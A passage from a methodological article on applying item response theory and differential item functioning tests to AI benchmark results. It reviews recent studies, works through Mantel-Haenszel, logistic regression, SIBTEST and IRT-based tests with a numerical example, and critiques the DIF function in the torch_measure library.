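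Early researchers in language processing had too few systems to serve as test takers, so the evaluation scale that Lalor, Wu and Yu published in 2016 applied item response theory to human answers. In 2019 they instead fitted response models to the answers of 1,000 neural networks, which they had trained on versions of a training set damaged to varying degrees. By 2021 public leaderboards held enough systems to use directly, and Rodriguez and colleagues showed that item response models rank language systems more reliably than plain accuracy does.

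Most of the recent work is on making benchmarks shorter. For *metabench*, Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2024) collected 152 million responses from 6,875 models on six popular benchmarks, including MMLU and TruthfulQA. They fitted two-, three- and four-parameter item response models to 350 items from each benchmark and kept the most informative items. The final 858 of 28,632 items reproduced the score on each full benchmark with a typical error of 1.24 percentage points.

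The choice of response model made almost no difference to their predictions. On MMLU, the typical error was 1.04 points with the two-parameter model and 1.07 with the four-parameter model. This is less reassuring for DIF analysis than for score prediction, because DIF analysis examines single items, and errors in the curves of single items largely cancel when a total score averages over hundreds of them.

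Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, used the same six benchmarks to choose items for each model as testing proceeds. They fitted two-parameter models to the results of 102 models. Their procedure then repeatedly picks the item with the greatest Fisher information at the current estimate of ability:

$$I_j(\theta) = a_j^2\, P_j(\theta)\,\bigl(1 - P_j(\theta)\bigr)$$

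Fisher information measures how precisely an answer would estimate the test taker's ability. It is greatest for highly discriminating items that the model has about an even chance of solving. A test of the method used a model's result on one benchmark to predict its rank on another benchmark of the same capability. With ten randomly chosen items and plain accuracy, the prediction was off by 20.0 places on average. Estimating ability from ten random items reduced this to 14.1, and choosing the items adaptively reduced it to 10.1.

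Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, audited 11 benchmarks containing 41,871 items, but with only 12 models. They added a fourth parameter $d$, a ceiling on the chance of success:

$$P(\theta) = c + \frac{d - c}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

An item with a wrong answer key might have a low ceiling, because even an excellent model would rarely match the key. The hardest items rarely had a difficulty above 1.0 on the ability scale, while the best models, such as DeepSeek-V3, were well above 3.0. At a discrimination of 1, with no floor or ceiling, a model at 3.0 has an 88% chance of solving an item at 1.0. Today's models are much stronger than DeepSeek-V3, so they would solve such items even more often.

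Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted a two-parameter model to each of eight safety benchmarks, which had 5,067 items in total after cleaning. Statistical tests rejected the Rasch model on all eight because the items differed greatly in discrimination. The researchers then ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying traits behind many correlated measurements, on the abilities estimated from the eight benchmarks. Three factors explained 77% of the variance between models: strictness in refusing, truthfulness and the handling of context-dependent harm.

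The matrices behind these results differ greatly in how much information they contain about a single item. With $N$ models, the standard error of an item's difficulty would be $2/\sqrt{N}$ logits if every model had a 50% chance of solving the item, all abilities were known and the discrimination was 1, but real standard errors are larger.

| Work | Models | Items | Smallest possible standard error of one difficulty (logits) |
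|---|---|---|---|
| Kipnis and colleagues | 5,055 (with results on all six benchmarks) | 28,632 | 0.03 |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 192 | 5,067 | 0.14 |
| Hofmann and colleagues | 102 | Six benchmarks | 0.20 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 12 | 41,871 | 0.58 |

*Multidimensional Item Response Theory under General Latent Distributions* (2026), a psychometric simulation study, uses 2,000 simulated test takers and either 20 or 50 items. OpenEval has more than 160,000 items and 444 models, but each dataset in it has responses from only 11 to 252 of those models. Its 10.7 million responses cover about 15% of the possible model-item pairs.

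### When the estimates can be trusted

In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested whether methods built for human exams work on such matrices. They took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks and generated artificial responses under three common response models, across 18,000 simulation conditions. They then checked how well different estimation methods recovered the values used to generate the responses.

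Their first estimation method, marginal maximum likelihood, is the standard one in psychometrics. It does not estimate each ability along with the item parameters. Instead, it treats abilities as random draws from a distribution $p(\theta)$, usually a normal one, and finds the item parameters that maximise

$$L = \prod_{i}\int \prod_{j} P_j(\theta)^{x_{ij}}\bigl(1-P_j(\theta)\bigr)^{1-x_{ij}}\, p(\theta)\, d\theta$$

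where $x_{ij}$ is the entry for model $i$ and item $j$. Markov chain Monte Carlo draws thousands of plausible sets of parameters, and their spread shows the uncertainty. Variational inference replaces that slow sampling with a simpler distribution that a computer can fit quickly. The remaining method was the neural network that Zhou and colleagues had proposed, which learns abilities in one branch and item parameters in another.

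Jiang and colleagues found that the classical methods can become infeasible on large benchmarks. The methods that scale up can give unreliable rankings and item parameters when there are few models or when abilities are far from normally distributed. Abilities in AI data are often skewed or clustered. Zhou and colleagues had mostly strong models and added four weak ones so that the items could distinguish between models of different ability. This was sensible, but it left them with a very small set of models in two clusters, and the simulations showed that estimates can be unreliable under those conditions.

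Zhou and colleagues offered evidence that their network was reliable. It predicted held-out answers correctly 80% of the time, against about 72% for conventional estimation. They also split the items in two, ranked the models on each half and compared the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, a measure of agreement that equals 1 when two rankings are identical. The network reached 1.00 and most other methods 0.97. But 12 models form only 66 pairs, so the difference is a single pair changing places. They also estimated item parameters from random subsets of the items, and the correlations with estimates from the full set were between 0.74 and 0.95. All the subsets used the same 12 models, however, so it is still unknown how the parameters would change with different models.

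In a more demanding test, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues divided their AI models into two halves, fitted the two-parameter item response model to each half, and picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first. In the second half, those items had only 28% as much discrimination on AdvBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and 38% as much on HarmBench. Most of their apparent advantage was due to chance. A DIF analysis that selects the items with the largest group differences will overestimate those differences for the same reason.

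Part of the problem is mathematical. If every observed model above some ability solves an item and none below does, a steeper curve always fits better, so the estimated discrimination grows without limit. This happens often with small groups of models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues added priors, mild assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values, and the retained discrimination rose to 68% on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench. They recommend such priors as standard practice for matrices of this size.

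*The Masked Advantage* (2026) found that right-or-wrong scores predicted held-out responses better than the probabilities that models assigned to the answer options, perhaps because the probabilities were noisy and poorly calibrated. It also found that maximum likelihood did as well as Monte Carlo sampling, or slightly better, with much less computation.

The number of models needed depends on the purpose. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) concludes that 12 are sufficient for stable estimates of difficulty, if they span a wide range of ability and make up to 32 attempts at each item. That may be adequate for describing how hard a benchmark is overall. But a DIF analysis that split them into two equal groups would have only six models per group, and it would also have to estimate a difference between the groups on every item. The same work lists useful diagnostics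 for Monte Carlo sampling: whether separately started chains agree, how many effectively independent draws they contain, and how often the sampler breaks down. These show whether the computation has worked, but they can't show whether there are enough models, because a sampler can work correctly even when the resulting estimates are very uncertain.

A small simulation in the style of Jiang and colleagues is probably the best way to check whether a method can detect DIF with the number of models available. Analysts can use their estimated abilities and item parameters to generate artificial responses for that many models, build in a known amount of DIF, and see whether the method recovers it.

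### The theory of capability behind the numbers

Some critics object to item response models themselves. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper on the assumptions behind AI evaluation, that anyone who uses item response theory implicitly adopts one theory of what capability is. Using plain accuracy implies a different theory, in which capability is average performance and every item counts equally. The two theories can lead to different conclusions from the same answers.

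Take a test of 20 items, all with a difficulty of 0. Ten have a discrimination of 2 and ten have a discrimination of 0.5. Model A solves eight of the sharply discriminating items and four of the others, while model B solves four and eight. Both have an accuracy of 60%. In the two-parameter model, though, the estimate of ability depends on the weighted score $\sum_j a_j x_{ij}$, which is 18 for A and 12 for B. Their estimated abilities are 0.57 and −0.05. (In the Rasch model all the weights are equal, so two models with the same accuracy on the same items always have the same ability.)

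Jo and Wilson found a related discrepancy when they tested seven small open-weight models. One Qwen model was equally accurate on a word-category task and a sarcasm task, but its estimated ability was lower on the sarcasm task because those items were easier.

They also fitted models that replace the single ability with several skills. One version had no separate skill for world knowledge, so poor results on film recommendations could only lower the estimates of social reasoning. Another version included that skill, and its estimates of social reasoning were much higher for the same answers. In a DIF analysis, the choice of skills could determine whether the film items are flagged for a family of AI models with less knowledge of films.

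The objection is correct, but it is not specific to item response theory. Matching models on total score also assumes a theory, and Jo and Wilson say that no theory is strictly better than the others. DIF is always a difference between models that are equal in some respect. Analysts should say which respect and, as Jo and Wilson recommend for evaluations generally, repeat the analysis under another plausible theory. If an item is flagged whether models are matched on total scores or on two-parameter abilities, the weighting of items is not the reason for the flag. In Jo and Wilson's data, accuracy and estimated ability mostly ranked the models in the same order, so many conclusions may well be the same under either kind of matching.

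Their argument about wording is harder to answer. They add a term to each theory for the effect of an item's phrasing, and show that capability can be recovered only if this effect averages out to zero across natural phrasings. A benchmark usually has one phrasing per item, all written by the same people or software, so their stylistic habits don't average out. A response model can't correct this and may make it worse, because results on items that share a spurious feature tend to correlate across models. If there are enough of these items, the two-parameter model will treat what they have in common as ability and give them high discriminations, so high discrimination doesn't prove that an item is sound.

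### Checks before any DIF test

An analyst first needs to establish how many abilities the benchmark draws on, since AI models matched on one ability may differ in another. This number can be hard to settle, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found. One factor explained 47% of the variance in their eight abilities, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They also fitted statistical models with one to four dimensions directly to the items and measured how well each predicted the answers of AI models left out of the fitting. The second dimension improved the log-likelihood of those answers by 14,718, the third by 6,794 and the fourth by 2,286. Two dimensions scored best on a criterion that penalises extra parameters. The researchers chose three, but say they cannot cleanly decide between two and three.

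The number of dimensions also varies between studies. Kipnis and colleagues found a single factor behind their six benchmarks that correlated at 0.94 with the total score. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) fitted three factors to the same 5,055 models and 858 items, one of them mostly specific to TruthfulQA. Zheng and Yang used 128 dimensions for MMLU.

Extra dimensions can matter in practice even within one benchmark. Ai2, an American research institute, analysed 100 open-weight models with a tool called BenchMIRT and found two abilities, safety and general reasoning. HarmBench's copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics, were much less aligned with safety than some of its other questions. A DIF analysis that matched models on their HarmBench totals might flag the copyright questions for that reason alone, as with Zieky's geometry questions.

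But matching on extra factors can also hide a spurious feature, as Zheng and Yang's adjustment might, if one of those factors reflects the feature. OpenEval's creators found such a factor in a task from bAbI, an old set of reasoning exercises. The task is meant to test basic deduction. Each item gives facts such as "Sheep are afraid of mice" and "Jessica is a sheep", then asks what one of the animals is afraid of. When the researchers grouped the items by their factor loadings, the groups matched the correct answers. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" were in one group, 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" were in another, and nearly all the "mouse" and "cat" items were in a third. Models evidently differ in which animal they tend to name.

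Fitting a curve of the wrong shape can also create false DIF. For example, a multiple-choice item with a discrimination of 1, a difficulty of 0 and a guessing floor of 0.25 in both groups has no DIF. If the focal models all have an ability of about −2 and the reference models are all at about 2, they succeed 34% and 91% of the time, respectively. An analyst who knows these abilities but fits the Rasch model, which has no floor, will find a difficulty of −1.3 for the focal group and −0.3 for the reference group, a full logit of false DIF. Floors can appear outside multiple-choice tests too. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a floor improved the fit on only one of their eight benchmarks, HarmBench, and they suggest that a lenient automatic judge passes some answers regardless of ability.

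A simple plot can reveal gross misfit. OpenEval sorted 66 models into six equal bins by their score on the rest of MMLU and plotted each bin's success rate on a single item. For one item, the rate rose with the score, as it should. For two others, some models that did well on the rest of the benchmark did worse on the item. Such items may be faulty, and fit statistics can help find them. However, with 11 models per bin, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 15 percentage points, so the plot will miss subtle misfit.

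The two groups must also overlap in ability. If reference models average 1.5 and focal models −1.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group, only about one model in 700 is on the other group's side of the midpoint. With 50 models per group, there would probably be no equally able pairs. An item response model still produces a DIF estimate, but it does so by extrapolating each group's curve to abilities where that group has no models. This extrapolation caused the false DIF in the example with the guessing floor. Plotting the two ability distributions is the easiest way to notice the problem.

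Finally, items that all or no models solve have no finite difficulty estimate without a prior. Hofmann and colleagues point out that all items unsolved by their 102 models received the same maximum difficulty, although some must be harder than others. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed items with no variation. This is harmless when every model in the pool gets the same result, because such items contain no evidence of a difference between groups. The number of these items grows as models improve. OpenEval reports that many of the items it sampled from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, were already very easy for models released after June 2024.

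Stricter filters can remove the items that a DIF analysis is meant to find. Kipnis and colleagues removed items with an average accuracy above 95%. If 90% of the models belong to the reference group and solve an item 98% of the time, while the focal models solve it 70% of the time, the average is 95.2% and this filter removes the item. They also dropped items whose correlation with the total score was close to zero. A spurious feature that mainly helps weak models flattens an item's curve and lowers that correlation, so this second filter may remove the most suspicious items. Both rules make sense for building a short benchmark, but a DIF analysis should start from the unfiltered matrix and look at success rates within each group before dropping anything.

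## Computing the statistics, with a worked example

The four standard procedures in DIF analysis are the Mantel-Haenszel test, logistic regression, SIBTEST, and tests based on item response models. All four compare equally able test takers from two groups. The first three usually match test takers on a score, such as the total score on the benchmark, while the fourth estimates ability and item parameters together.

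Suppose that 40 reference models and 40 focal models have answered every item in a benchmark. On one item, 26 reference models (65%) and 16 focal models (40%) answer correctly. The reference models also tend to have higher total scores, so impact may explain part of this 25-point gap.

### The Mantel-Haenszel test

The Mantel-Haenszel test sorts the models into strata by matching score and compares the two groups within each stratum. In stratum $k$, let $A_k$ and $B_k$ be the numbers of reference models that get the item right and wrong, $C_k$ and $D_k$ the same numbers for focal models, and $N_k$ the total number of models. The common odds ratio is

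$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\sum_k A_k D_k / N_k}{\sum_k B_k C_k / N_k}$$

A ratio of 1 means no DIF, and a ratio above 1 means that the item is harder for the focal group. ETS converts the ratio to its delta scale:

$$\Delta = -2.35 \ln \hat\alpha$$

The minus sign makes delta negative when the item is harder for the focal group. With three strata, the example looks like this:

| Stratum | Reference right/wrong | Focal right/wrong | $A_kD_k/N_k$ | $B_kC_k/N_k$ | Expected reference successes | Variance |
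|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low scores | 4/6 | 3/12 | 1.92 | 0.72 | 2.8 | 1.26 |
| Middle scores | 9/6 | 6/9 | 2.70 | 1.20 | 7.5 | 1.94 |
| High scores | 13/2 | 7/3 | 1.56 | 0.56 | 12.0 | 1.00 |
| Sum | 26/14 | 16/24 | 6.18 | 2.48 | 22.3 | 4.20 |

The common odds ratio is 6.18/2.48, or 2.49, and delta is −2.15. If a reference model has a 50% chance of success, a focal model with a similar total score has a 29% chance. The gap in success rates averages 19 percentage points across the strata, so differences in total score explain only about 6 of the original 25 points.

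The last two columns are for the significance test. Without DIF, the reference group should get its proportional share of the correct answers in each stratum. In the low stratum, 10 of the 25 models belong to the reference group and seven models succeed, so the expected number of reference successes is 7 × 10/25, or 2.8. The test compares the observed and expected totals:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{\left(\left|\sum_k A_k - \sum_k E(A_k)\right| - 0.5\right)^2}{\sum_k \text{Var}(A_k)} = \frac{(|26 - 22.3| - 0.5)^2}{4.20} = 2.44$$

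The variance in each stratum is the product of the numbers of reference models, focal models, right answers and wrong answers, divided by $N_k^2(N_k - 1)$. A chi-square of 2.44 with one degree of freedom has a p-value of about 0.12. The effect looks large, but it is not statistically significant. (Subtracting 0.5 is a continuity correction, which makes the test more cautious in small samples. Without it, the p-value would be 0.07, which is still above the usual 0.05.)

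The test works best when the odds ratio is roughly the same in every stratum. Here the three ratios are 2.67, 2.25 and 2.79, so pooling them is reasonable. With non-uniform DIF, opposite effects in different strata can cancel. In the earlier example with discriminations of 1 and 0.5, if equal numbers of models from each group had abilities of −2 and 2, the focal group's advantage among weak models would offset its disadvantage among strong ones, giving a pooled odds ratio of 1. Reliance on option length is easier to detect because the effect doesn't change direction. In the example with guessing floors of 0.25 and 0.60, the gap in log-odds only shrinks, from 1.3 among weak models to 0.7 among strong ones.

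The matching score must also be a good measure of ability. Holland and Thayer showed that under the Rasch model, an item with the same curve in both groups satisfies the Mantel-Haenszel condition for no DIF (explained in Zwick, 1989, *When Do Item Response Function and Mantel-Haenszel Definitions of Differential Item Functioning Coincide?*). This is because, under that model, the total score, including the item under study, contains all the information about ability in the responses. However, the Rasch model did not fit any of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' safety benchmarks, and without it, AI models with the same total can differ in estimated ability.

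AI benchmarks cause two further problems. The first is that few models share a score. Exam analysts can often give every total score its own stratum because thousands of candidates share a few dozen possible scores. On a benchmark with 1,000 items, 80 models might have 80 different totals. A stratum with only one model contributes nothing to the odds ratio, so the analyst has to combine scores into wider strata, and one group may still be somewhat more able than the other within a stratum. The second problem is missing answers. Winsteps' *Mantel and Mantel-Haenszel DIF statistics*, a help page for a Rasch analysis program, explains that the Mantel-Haenszel test expects complete data because it relies on raw scores. Winsteps instead forms the strata from estimated abilities.

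### The ETS categories

ETS sorts items into three categories using both the size of delta and its statistical significance. *Checking Equity* gives the rules:

| Category | Condition |
|---|---|
| A, negligible | Delta is not significantly different from 0, or its absolute value is below 1 |
| B, moderate | All items that meet neither the A nor the C condition |
| C, large | The absolute value of delta is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1 |

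The delta boundaries of 1 and 1.5 are about 0.43 and 0.64 logits. If a reference model has a 50% chance of success on an item, an equally able focal model has a 39% chance at a delta of −1 and a 35% chance at −1.5.

The example item belongs in category A. Its delta of −2.15 is well past the boundary for large DIF, but its standard error is 1.18, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about −4.5 to 0.2. "Undetermined" would be a more accurate label for such an item than "negligible", which is misleading because the data are compatible with both no DIF and very large DIF. With that standard error, an item would need a delta of about −2.9, or an odds ratio of 3.5, to reach category C. The rule is strict even for exams. *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012) found that it often has low detection rates in large samples.

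Large groups have the opposite problem, since very small differences can be statistically significant. An online tutorial by Derek Briggs and Claude Code, an AI coding tool, analyses a 31-item mathematics test taken by 755 female and 745 male test-takers. Eight items had p-values below 0.05, but five of those had deltas between −1 and 1, and the other three showed moderate DIF.

### Logistic regression

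Logistic regression replaces the strata with an equation. For model $i$, let $X_i$ be the matching score and let $G_i$ be 1 in the focal group and 0 in the reference group. The log-odds of success on the item are

$$\log\frac{P_i}{1-P_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_1X_i + \beta_2G_i + \beta_3X_iG_i$$

The analyst fits three versions of this equation. The first contains only the score, the second adds the group term $\beta_2$, and the third adds the group-by-score term $\beta_3$. If the second version fits significantly better than the first, the item shows uniform DIF. If the third fits significantly better than the second, the DIF is non-uniform. The test statistic in both cases is twice the improvement in log-likelihood, which the analyst compares to a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom.

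Coding the three strata of the example as −1, 0 and 1 gives a $\beta_2$ of −0.91, so the item is 0.91 logits harder for focal models. Multiplying by 2.35 converts this to a delta of −2.14, almost the same as the Mantel-Haenszel result. The two results agree because the Mantel-Haenszel test closely corresponds to a logistic regression that treats the matching score as a set of categories. The test statistic for uniform DIF is 3.36, with a p-value of 0.07, and the statistic for non-uniform DIF is practically zero.

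This method assumes that the log-odds rise linearly with the matching score. A guessing floor breaks that assumption and can cause false DIF, as it does in the Rasch model. *Checking Equity* describes a version with a guessing parameter but warns that it sometimes fails to converge.

With AI benchmarks, the analyst can easily add another matching score. If models with the same total score differ in geometry ability, the analyst can add a geometry score from another benchmark to the equation alongside the total. If an item shows DIF without the geometry score but not with it, the DIF probably reflects a difference in geometry ability.

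Analysts often describe the size of DIF by the change in a pseudo-R-squared, a measure of how much better the equation predicts the answers than an equation with only an intercept. Nagelkerke's version is

$$R^2 = \frac{1 - \exp\left((D - D_0)/n\right)}{1 - \exp(-D_0/n)}$$

where $n$ is the number of models, $D$ is the deviance of the fitted equation (−2 times its log-likelihood) and $D_0$ is the deviance with only an intercept. In the example, adding the group term raises $R^2$ from 0.218 to 0.264, a change of 0.046.

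The example item's change of 0.046 is negligible by an older rule and moderate by a newer one. Zumbo and Thomas suggested in 1997 that a change below 0.13 is negligible and a change of at least 0.26 is large. In 2001, Jodoin and Gierl lowered these boundaries to 0.035 and 0.070.

### SIBTEST and bundles of items

SIBTEST, short for Simultaneous Item Bias Test, compares success rates directly. It sorts models by their score on items other than the one under study and averages the gap between the groups:

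$$\hat\beta = \sum_k \pi_k\left(\bar Y_{Rk} - \bar Y_{Fk}\right)$$

Here $\bar Y_{Rk}$ and $\bar Y_{Fk}$ are the success rates of the reference and focal models in stratum $k$, and $\pi_k$ is the share of all models in that stratum. Positive values mean the item is harder for the focal group, which is the opposite of delta's sign convention. If we treat the example's three strata as scores on the other items, $\hat\beta$ is 0.19, the 19-point gap found earlier. Its standard error is about 0.11, so $\hat\beta$ divided by its standard error is 1.8, just short of the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level.

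This simple version assumes that the groups have the same distribution of ability. If they do not, two models with the same observed score may not be equally able. Suppose that reference models average 70 on a test, focal models average 50, and 80% of the variance in scores within each group reflects real differences. If a reference model and a focal model both score 60, the reference model was probably unlucky and has an expected true score of 62, while the focal model was probably lucky and has an expected true score of 58. Shealy and Stout, who developed SIBTEST, therefore use a regression to adjust the success rates in each stratum. The adjustment matters most on short tests, because luck has little effect on the total score of a benchmark with hundreds of sound items.

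A variant called crossing SIBTEST handles non-uniform DIF. It estimates the score at which the advantage switches from one group to the other, then reverses the sign of the gaps above that score so that opposite effects add up instead of cancelling.

SIBTEST can also test a bundle, a set of items that share some property. The analyst replaces the success rate on one item with the average number of bundle items that models get right, and matches the models on the items outside the bundle. *Item-Bundle DIF Hypothesis-Testing* (Douglas et al., 1996) proposed methods for selecting bundles, whose items need not be adjacent in the test.

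Bundles suit a hypothesis about a spurious feature because the feature's effect on any one item may be too small to detect. Suppose the longest option is correct in 30 items, and each is 5 percentage points easier for focal models than for equally able reference models. With 40 models per group and a standard error of 11 points per item, testing the items one at a time would probably miss most of these differences. For the whole bundle, the expected gap is 1.5 items. If answers to different items are independent given ability, the standard error is $0.11 \times \sqrt{30}$, or about 0.6 items. The gap is then 2.5 standard errors, which is significant at the 5% level. If some focal models rely on length much more than others, their answers to these items will correlate and the standard error will be larger. SIBTEST accounts for this by estimating the standard error from the variation in the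 models' bundle scores.

The analyst should choose the bundle from the feature alone, before looking at which items show DIF. Roussos and Stout recommended this order in *A multidimensionality-based DIF analysis paradigm* (1996) because experts often cannot explain why a statistical test flagged an item. In *Development of a SIBTEST Bundle Methodology for Improving Test Equity*, Stout, Bolt and colleagues later developed a bundle method for the GRE, an American graduate admission test, to isolate the conceptual causes of DIF.

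If focal models rely more on option length, items with a long right option should be easier for them, and items with a long wrong option should be harder. The two kinds of item need separate bundles, because their effects would cancel in a single one. Testing both predictions is also more convincing, because a general advantage in ability cannot produce both effects. Some other difference between the two sets of items still could.

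The items outside the bundle set the ability scale, so they must be free of the feature. They must also measure the same construct as the bundled items. If all geometry questions had long right answers, a bundle based on answer length would also be a geometry bundle. The analyst could avoid this by balancing topics inside and outside the bundle.

### Tests based on item response models

To test one item for DIF with the two-parameter model, the analyst fits the data twice. The restricted fit gives the item the same discrimination $a$ and intercept $d$ in both groups, while the free fit lets both parameters differ. Both fits allow the groups to have different distributions of ability, and anchor items, which have the same parameters in both groups, keep them on a common scale. Halpin, in *Part 2*, of a workshop on DIF, covers this test and the selection of anchors. The likelihood-ratio statistic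 is

$$G^2 = 2\left(\ln L_{\text{free}} - \ln L_{\text{restricted}}\right)$$

If the item has no DIF, $G^2$ approximately follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom, one for each parameter the free fit releases. Testing $a$ and $d$ in separate steps distinguishes non-uniform from uniform DIF.

A Wald test needs only the free fit. Let $v$ be the vector of differences between the two groups' estimates and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of those differences. The statistic is

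$$W = v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v$$

With only one parameter, the Wald statistic is the squared difference divided by its squared standard error. The Wald test is faster when a benchmark has thousands of items, because the likelihood-ratio test requires a new fit for every item. However, the Wald test depends heavily on the estimated covariance matrix, which can be unreliable with few models. The likelihood-ratio test is usually safer in small samples, though neither test can make up for a lack of data. With 40 models per group, the smallest possible standard error for a difference in difficulty is about 0.45 logits on an item with a discrimination of 1, so even a shift of 0.8 logits would not be significant.

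Unlike the Mantel-Haenszel test, these tests give more weight to items that discriminate sharply, and they can include models that answered different subsets of items, provided the missing answers are not related to how the models would have done. But they require that the chosen curve fit the items, that the assumed distribution of ability be roughly right and that the anchors be free of DIF. *Checking Equity* recommends groups of over 500 for its three-parameter Wald test, and few collections of AI results have groups that large.

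### Which procedure to choose

The Mantel-Haenszel test is the sensible starting point for a complete matrix with around 100 models. *Checking Equity* recommends it for small samples, and anyone can check the result by hand. Logistic regression is a good second analysis because it can detect non-uniform DIF and include more than one matching score. Analysts who have a particular feature in mind should test a bundle before searching individual items. Item response models are most useful when there are several hundred models per group, or when different models have answered different items.

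Running more than one procedure on the same item is worthwhile, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem. The three procedures in the example produced similar gaps because they used the same 80 answers and the same strata. If the strata had matched the models badly, all three would have been wrong in the same way. An item response model with separately chosen anchors offers a more independent check.

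### The revised effect-size thresholds of 2026

Different effect sizes can give the same item different labels, as the two R-squared rules did. To make the labels consistent, *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková, 2026) simulated 1,008 combinations of test length, sample size, ability distribution and DIF, with 1,000 datasets for each. It kept the ETS boundaries of 1 and 1.5 for delta, which depended little on sample size, and used regression to find equivalent boundaries for other measures of uniform DIF.

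| Measure of uniform DIF | Earlier boundaries (moderate, large) | 2026 boundaries | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute delta | 1, 1.5 | 1, 1.5 | 2.15 |
| Change in R-squared | 0.035, 0.070 | 0.010, 0.021 | 0.046 |
| SIBTEST's absolute $\hat\beta$ | 0.059, 0.088 | 0.085, 0.122 | 0.19 |

The new R-squared boundaries are less than a third of the old ones, so the example item's DIF classification changes from moderate to large, which matches its classification by delta. For non-uniform DIF, the new R-squared boundaries are even lower, at 0.002 and 0.008. The SIBTEST boundaries for uniform DIF rose, and Cichrová and colleagues recommend them only for samples of at least 500. In their smallest simulated samples, of 100 test takers, SIBTEST's $\hat\beta$ correlated with delta at only 0.16.

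They also propose boundaries for the area between the two groups' item curves, which previously had none. Under the two-parameter model with uniform DIF, this area equals the shift in difficulty. Multiplying it by the item's discrimination gives the gap in log-odds. The boundaries for that gap are 0.426 and 0.638, which are the ETS boundaries divided by 2.35. Without this adjustment, a shift in difficulty can be misleading, because a delta of 1 corresponds to a shift of 0.85 logits on an item with a discrimination of 0.5 but only 0.28 logits on an item with a discrimination of 1.5.

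With the new boundaries, the change in R-squared put 63% of simulated items with uniform DIF in the correct category, up from 27%. Delta classified 59% correctly. The correct category depended on the true area between the curves, with boundaries derived from delta, so the improvement mainly shows that the measures now agree better. It is not evidence that DIF starts to matter in practice at a delta of 1.

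The measures can still disagree under the new boundaries. The researchers tested the boundaries on a health survey of 180,553 adolescents, comparing 15-year-olds with 11-year-olds who had the same overall level of complaints. For a question about difficulty sleeping, the old boundaries classified the change in R-squared as negligible and delta as large. The new ones classified the change in R-squared as moderate and delta still as large, but moved a third measure, the average gap in response rates, from moderate to negligible. That third value was close to the boundary, which is a good reason to report the effect size as well as the category.

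AI researchers need to be especially careful with the new R-squared boundaries. In groups like those in the example, chance alone would produce an average R-squared change of about 0.014 on an item with no DIF. That is above the new boundary for moderate DIF, and around a fifth of DIF-free items would be above the boundary for large DIF. Cichrová and colleagues avoid this by assigning a size category only to items with statistically significant DIF.

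### The DIF function in torch_measure

AIMS Foundations' *torch_measure*, a Python library for evaluating AI systems, has a function that calculates Mantel-Haenszel statistics. In May 2026, PyPI (2026), the main public repository of Python packages, listed only one release of it, version 0.1.0, dated 13 May. The latest documentation build stored in June contained the same DIF code described here.

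The function in AIMS Foundations' *Source code for torch_measure.metrics.validity* (2026) adds up each model's correct answers and divides the models into five bins at the quintiles of the total scores. For each item, it pools the two-by-two tables from the five bins into one odds ratio, converts the ratio to delta and flags the item if delta is above 1 or below −1. It does not test for significance.

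If the 80 models in the worked example had only three different total scores, two of the function's five bins would be empty and the other three would match the three strata. The function would then return an odds ratio of 0.40 and a delta of +2.15, and flag the item. The ETS rules put the same item in category A because its delta is not significantly different from zero.

The delta is positive because the function divides the focal group's odds by the reference group's, the reverse of the ETS calculation, but keeps the minus sign in the delta formula. A positive delta therefore means that the item is harder for the focal group. Anyone who read the output by the ETS convention would conclude that the item favours the models it disadvantages. This mistake is easy to make. Briggs's tutorial first describes an odds ratio above 1 as favouring women, then correctly interprets a ratio of 0.83 as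 favouring them.

Flagging items on the size of delta alone matters more. With a standard error of 1.18, a DIF-free item has roughly a 40% chance of a delta beyond 1 in either direction. On a benchmark of 1,000 such items, the function would flag about 400. torch_measure's documentation page, *Psychometric Metrics*, lists a Mantel-Haenszel chi-square among the results, but the function does not return one. It also returns no standard errors or confidence intervals, although Stanford AIMS Lab's page on *torch_measure* says that results always include uncertainty.

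The function can also miss extreme DIF. Suppose a leaked item is in the training data of all 40 focal models and they all answer it correctly, but only 20 of the 40 reference models answer it correctly. The denominator of the function's odds ratio is then zero, because no focal model is wrong in any bin. The code sets the ratio to 1 in such cases, which gives a delta of 0, so the function doesn't flag the item. If the two groups' results were swapped, the function would report a delta of about 54 and flag the item.

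Five bins are a reasonable choice for 80 models, but models within each bin still differ somewhat in ability. If abilities in each group have a standard deviation of one logit and the group averages are one logit apart, the groups still differ by about 0.2 logits in the top and bottom bins. On an item with a discrimination of 1, this would create a false delta of about 0.2 in size, which is small compared with the flagging threshold. Missing answers could cause larger errors. If a model's answer to an item is missing, the function leaves the model out of that item's table but counts the answer as wrong in the model's total score. A strong model that answered only half of the benchmark would therefore be matched with much weaker models.

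Users can work around most of these problems. Coding the reference group as 1 and the focal group as 0 restores the ETS sign, but it also reverses the direction in which the function misses extreme DIF. Items that one group always gets right therefore need a separate check. Computing the chi-square takes only a few more lines of code. Alternatively, the R package difR offers Mantel-Haenszel procedures, logistic regression and several other DIF methods.

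## Putting the groups on a common scale

All four procedures need a way to identify reference and focal models of equal ability. The only evidence of ability is the models' answers, which DIF may already have distorted. Analysts therefore have to assume something about the items before they can estimate DIF in any of them. If that assumption is wrong, any of the procedures can flag sound items and miss faulty ones.

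### The trade-off between ability and item effects

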